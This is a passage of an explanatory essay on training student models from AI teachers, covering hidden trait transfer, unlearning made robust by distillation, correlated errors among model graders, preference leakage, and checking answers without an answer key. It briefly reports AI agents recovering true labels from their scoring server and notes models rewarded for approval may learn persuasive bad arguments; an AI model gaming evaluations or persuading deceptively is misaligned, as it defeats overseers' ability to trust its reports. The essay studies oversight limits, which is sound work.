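The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. One instruction described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method sometimes recovered the trait even when a student trained on the same data had not picked it up, and some of those students did pick it up after the researchers changed the training method. So the absence of a trait in a student doesn't prove that the data are free of it.

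### A capability that stays behind

A fresh student can also fail to acquire a capability its teacher still has. Developers sometimes train a model to stop using a dangerous capability, which is called unlearning. This often only suppresses the capability, so someone with access to the model's parameters can restore it with a little more training.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a small model that had learned English and Korean. They trained it to match the outputs of a model that had learned only English, until the two behaved almost identically. They then trained both on Korean text, and the bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random parameters and imitated the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model.

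The researchers next took teachers that had learned both languages and suppressed their Korean with one of three unlearning methods. Fresh students trained to imitate these teachers on ordinary text were again much slower to learn Korean than the teachers were to recover it. The same happened with models that were made to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Some students learned the missing skill about as slowly as a model that had never seen it, which suggests that these students lacked it altogether.

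Someone could restore the teacher's hidden capability with little effort, but would have to teach it to the student almost from scratch. The student may therefore be more trustworthy than its teacher, even if both give the same answers in ordinary tests.

This resembles Lackey's Creationist Teacher case, in which pupils learn about evolution from Stella but don't pick up the creationism she keeps to herself. A student that starts from the original bilingual model is more like a fellow creationist who has learned to give the same lesson, because it gives the right answers but already had the suppressed capability before training. The comparison is also limited by subliminal learning, in which a teacher's data can pass on a trait that nobody would notice in the data.

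Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβN,

where θₛ is the suppressed model, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the original to replace. If α is zero, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. In the small experiments, more damage generally made the capability harder to restore, but also made the repair more expensive. The strongest version was about as resistant as a model retrained without the unwanted data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

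The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from which the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to weapons. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5%. The researchers think it fell because the repair used too little data. A fresh student's resistance to relearning also depends on how well the capability was suppressed in its teacher. One arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and its student was less resistant than the students of better-suppressed teachers.

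### When to expect each outcome

Which traits a student picks up from its teacher depends mainly on whether those traits affect the outputs the student imitates and on what the student could already do before training.

| What the teacher has | How the student trains | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A visible error that the student almost never makes | On the teacher's answers, or with forward KL | The student soon makes it too |
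| The same error | With reverse KL on its own answers | Little change at first, but possible adoption later |
| A visible error that the student sometimes makes | With either KL | The student soon makes it more often |
| A hidden preference | On unrelated data, from the same base model | Often passes on, though this varies with the trait and the training method |
| A hidden preference | On unrelated data, from a different base model | Usually passes on weakly, if at all |
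| A suppressed capability | From a copy of the original model | Stays hidden but is easy to restore |
| A suppressed capability | From random parameters | Mostly absent, if the teacher hides it well |

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that giving a student different starting parameters from its teacher's would weaken the hidden preferences it picks up but might not eliminate them. Lee and colleagues tested only whether a teacher's suppressed capabilities returned in such a student, so their results do not settle whether it would also be free of the teacher's hidden preferences.

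## How anyone could tell that the student is better

A student can be more reliable than its teacher even when no one has good reason to believe it. Suppose a teacher answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer who has no other answer key scores the student against the teacher's answers. A student that copies every answer scores 100, while one that answers every question correctly scores 80. This test can never show that the student is better, because the teacher's score is 100 by definition. EleutherAI advises verifying results against a more reliable standard, but this helps only developers who have one.

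### Checking a fuel gauge against itself

Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone uses a source of information to establish that same source's reliability. Jonathan Vogel published the standard example in 2000, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets it out step by step. A driver named Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge, which is highly reliable, but she does not know that it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and from these she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never measured the fuel in any other way.

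Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne reads the dial reliably, the gauge is reliable, and generalizing from many cases is a reliable way to reason. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she now knows her gauge is reliable. Vogel thinks she plainly does not know this, and concludes that reliabilism must be wrong. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* points out that the argument works just as well against a reliabilist account of justification.

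Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. Requiring them to know this first would avoid the problem, but it seems to rule out knowledge altogether. People usually find out that a source is reliable by learning that some of what it tells them is true. To learn that, they need another source, whose reliability they would also have to establish first, and sooner or later they run out of new sources.

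The main reply is that bootstrapping fails only as a means of persuasion. William Alston held that a circular argument can justify its conclusion if the source is reliable, although it will never convince anyone who doubts the source. He conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could defend crystal balls in the same way. The reply does not fit Roxanne's case well, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge. She doesn't know whether it works, and her procedure seems to leave her no better informed.

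Bayes' theorem gives a simple explanation of why. After any test,

new odds that the source is reliable = old odds × (chance of this result if it is reliable) / (chance of this result if it is not).

Roxanne's two beliefs will match whether the gauge works or not, so the fraction is 1 and her odds should stay where they were.

Some self-tests are slightly more informative than this. In Cohen's version, a person looks at a series of colored cards, believes each card is the color it looks, and concludes that their color vision is reliable. Cohen allows that the test provides some evidence, because the person could have noticed a problem if the colors kept changing. But they would reach the same conclusion if red things always looked green to them. Similarly, a developer who asks a model the same question many times can discover that its answers vary at random, but not that it has learned the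 wrong answer.

### When a valid argument adds no support

In *Closure and Transmission Again*, the philosopher Crispin Wright describes a more general fault, which he calls transmission failure. An argument can be valid and have well-supported premises without giving anyone a new reason to believe its conclusion. This happens when the evidence supports the premises only for someone who already accepts the conclusion.

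In his example, Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins who dress alike. A man who knows them both well still can't tell which one he is looking at when he sees her alone. He sees a girl who looks exactly like Jessica and, because he knows that Jocelyn is out of town, he is entitled to conclude that the girl is Jessica. It follows that she is not Jocelyn, but this inference gives him no new reason to believe that, because he could identify her as Jessica only by first ruling out Jocelyn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) adds a variant in which he sees the girl's passport, which is in Jessica's name. The same inference now gives him a new reason to believe that she is not Jocelyn.

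Suppose Roxanne's only information about how full her tank is comes from the fuel gauge. A reading of "full" is evidence about the tank only if the gauge works, so she can't use her belief that the tank is full as evidence that the gauge works. A developer who counts a student's answers as correct because they match the teacher's has the same problem. The student may be good, and the developer may have other grounds for thinking so, but the match with the teacher adds no support.

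Jim Pryor replies to Wright that people can rely on their evidence without first ruling out every possible fault in it. Seeming to see a hand is a good reason to believe there is a hand, as long as nothing suggests otherwise. Wright disagrees, but Pryor's position is attractive for perception because nobody can check their senses without using them. It is much less useful to a developer who already knows that the teacher makes mistakes, because that knowledge is a reason for doubt, and Pryor accepts that reasons for doubt defeat this default trust.

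### What agreement is worth

Developers often have a second model grade the first, and take agreement between them as a sign that an answer is right. Suppose a teacher and a grader are each right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right with a probability of

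0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%.

If the grader is a copy of the teacher, they always agree, and the answer is still right only 80% of the time.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. For two models that are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and, for two equally accurate models, 1 if they always make the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for false statements that two models both accept. The table applies it to the teacher and grader.

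| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | Agreed answers that are right | Teacher's errors that the grader exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 89% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Agreement between models becomes less informative as it becomes more common. Two models that agree on nearly everything may both be excellent, or one may be repeating the other's mistakes.

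### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

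When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own answers were wrong. Any model at the teacher's level is therefore likely to underrate a student that has become more accurate than its teacher.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured two models' similarity by how much more they agreed than their accuracy would predict. They had nine judge models decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. Judges tended to give higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher grades were deserved, because models similar to a good judge also tend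 to be good, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar errors. This makes it harder to find a good grader, and perhaps a useful teacher. When Goel and colleagues trained strong students on weak teachers' labels, the students gained less on tasks where student and teacher had been more similar before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after they accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

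A grader can also favor a student because the student learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of answers, and had the three models judge contests between the students. To measure a judge's favoritism, they averaged the win rates that it and a rival judge gave its student, then calculated how far its own rate was above that average. For example, if GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's rate would be a fifth above it. The final score averages this excess over both judges.

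For students based on Qwen2.5-14B, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 37.1% on one set of prompts and 18.6% on another. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, but both judges could still be biased. The score only compares them with each other, so two judges with the same preferences would get a score of zero however biased they were. Scores tended to be larger for smaller students, perhaps because those students had mostly learned features such as format and wording.

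### Larger and more varied panels

Adding more graders helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18, and no number of similar judges could bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

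The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 questions, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had been just as accurate individually but made independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the pattern is similar on exam questions with definite answers, where ambiguity is a less plausible explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

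A grader from a different company or model family may still accept nearly as many of the same false statements as one from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

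A grader has to be accurate as well as different from the model it grades, as the formula for joint errors shows. Suppose a model and its grader are each wrong on 20% of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They are then both wrong on 9.8% of the questions. A new grader whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the model's lowers this to 8.2% if it is as accurate as the old one, but only to 9.5% if it is wrong 25% of the time.

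### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Checking for contradictions can expose some of these errors. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and we can tell this without knowing which statement is true. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error.

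Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true one. These six contradictions prove six shared errors. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true statement, and if both reject it, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth. The test therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors but no useful maximum. In the experiments, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone showed that the figure was at least 11%.

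The minimum is least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most want to use. Training a student to be consistent removes the contradictions but may leave the errors in place.

### Two worlds that look the same

Li and Cai construct two worlds that nobody can tell apart without true answers. Both worlds have three features, u, z and v, each of which is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. In both, the teacher's label is 2u + z + v, and the student learns 2u + z because it cannot represent v. The truth is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other.

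| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | u/2 + v | −u/2 − v |
| Teacher's error | 3u/2 + z | 5u/2 + z + 2v |
| Teacher's average squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 3u/2 + z − v | 5u/2 + z + v |
| Student's average squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

Dropping v makes the student worse than the teacher in the first world, where the teacher is right about v, and better in the second, where the teacher has v backwards. Without true labels, any method of deciding whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

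What the developer lacks is a single number. For any student of the kind that Li and Cai study,

gain = (average of label² − average of answer²) − 2 × average of (truth × dropped part),

where the label is the teacher's, the answer is the student's and the dropped part is the difference between them. The developer can calculate everything in the first bracket, which here is 6 − 5 = 1. The dropped part is v, and the average of truth × v is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second. The gain is therefore 1 − 2 = −1 or 1 + 2 = 3.

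The developer can estimate the missing average by multiplying each true label by the dropped part and averaging the results. In this example a single accurate label is enough, because the product is always positive in the first world and always negative in the second. With noisy labels, the number needed grows with the variance of the noise and with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

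Judging several teachers at once can take more labels than judging one. In simulations where Li and Cai allowed a 10% chance of any wrong verdict, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for 2 to 256 teachers if the student dropped the same part of every teacher's labels. If the dropped parts were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 teachers to 749 for 256. These results are for linear students and squared error, and the simulations use artificial data.

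Yes-or-no questions also reduce the checking needed, because the comparison depends only on the questions on which student and teacher disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions and the student is right on 60 of those, which makes it two percentage points more accurate overall. If the two were equally good, the student would be right on about 50 of the 100, give or take 5, so 60 is fairly good evidence that it is better. An expert would have to answer only the 100 disputed questions to make this comparison, but finding the mistakes that the student inherited would require checking the other 900.

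Random samples can also miss rare kinds of question. If one question in 1,000 is about a particular drug, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no question about it.

### Checks that can expose a mistake

Passing a check is a reason to trust an answer when right answers are more likely to pass than wrong ones. Checking against held-out true answers meets this condition if neither the student nor its teacher had access to them. Using those answers for scoring can expose them, as when the Claude agents recovered true labels from their scoring server. An answer key may also contain its writers' misconceptions, and a student that learned the same misconceptions from the same kind of text would get credit for them.

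Experiments avoid this problem because their results do not depend on what anyone has written. If a student predicts that a compound will dissolve in water, a chemist can put some in water and check. But the developer can easily lose this independence by asking the teacher model to choose which predictions to test or to interpret unclear results.

Running a program is a quick test, but it shows only what the program does with the inputs someone tried. A sorting program that deletes repeated numbers will pass every test whose list has no repeated numbers. If the same model wrote the program and the tests, it may have overlooked repetitions both times.

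A formal proof covers every case, and a proof checker such as Lean checks it the same way regardless of how convincing it sounds or who wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because problems can be mistranslated, as some were in *JURY-RL*.

### Certifying an answer and certifying a model

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

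Nobody had to trust Claude to accept the result. The proof would be just as good if a much less reliable model had produced the same lines, or if Claude had first produced a thousand failed attempts. So the proof is very weak evidence of how often Claude is right when nobody checks. When someone asks Claude about a medicine or a contract, the answer comes without a proof, even though the same model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

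If a model is right on 99% of a large, representative test, a user has good grounds for trusting a typical answer, but the test does not show which answers are wrong. A formal check of a single answer would show whether that answer is correct.

Checking many of a model's answers can provide evidence about its error rate, as long as the answers aren't selected based on whether they are correct. Suppose a developer checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes. A model that was wrong 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting them all right, so this model's error rate on such questions is probably below 1%. If the developer had instead chosen 300 answers that had already passed a check, finding no mistakes would provide no evidence about the model's error rate.

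To test whether a model admits failure when it cannot find a proof, a tester could give it problems that have no solution and count how often it claims to have solved them. Even three hundred correct proofs would not show this.

### Questions without an answer key

Much of what people call a model's values can be checked in ordinary ways. A developer can look at the logs to see whether a model lied about running a test. Whether a proposed housing policy would raise rents is also a factual question, even if it takes years to answer. Ordinary checks don't settle which standard to apply, such as how much weight to give present tenants compared with people who have not yet moved to the city.

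Using people's judgments as the answer key for such questions raises the same problem as using the teacher's answers. A student with better moral judgment than theirs loses marks wherever it disagrees with them, but so does a student with worse judgment, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Model graders offer little help, because the bias Li and colleagues found in their preference leakage experiments was most pronounced on subjective questions.

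Consistency tests can show that a student contradicts itself less than its teacher. For example, a model that approves of a policy when its favored party proposes it, but condemns the same policy when the other party does, is making a mistake on almost any view of ethics. Passing such tests doesn't show that the student's values are better, because a consistently cruel model would also pass.

People might also read the student's reasons, think them over, and see whether their own views change. This is how people usually come to accept that someone else has better judgment. The check is useful if bad arguments tend not to persuade people. But a student rewarded in training for winning people's approval may have learned to make bad arguments persuasive, in which case changing people's minds would be weak evidence that it was right.

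Philosophers disagree about what would count as success. If moral claims are true only relative to what people would endorse after enough reflection, then careful reflection is the right test, and the difficulty is doing it well. If moral claims are true independently of what anyone would endorse, people can check their moral judgment only by using more of it, much as they can check their senses only by using their senses. Pryor's kind of default trust might then entitle them to rely on their own judgment where they have no reason to doubt it. This entitlement would not obviously extend to trusting a student model that disagrees with them, because the disagreement is a reason to doubt either the student or themselves.
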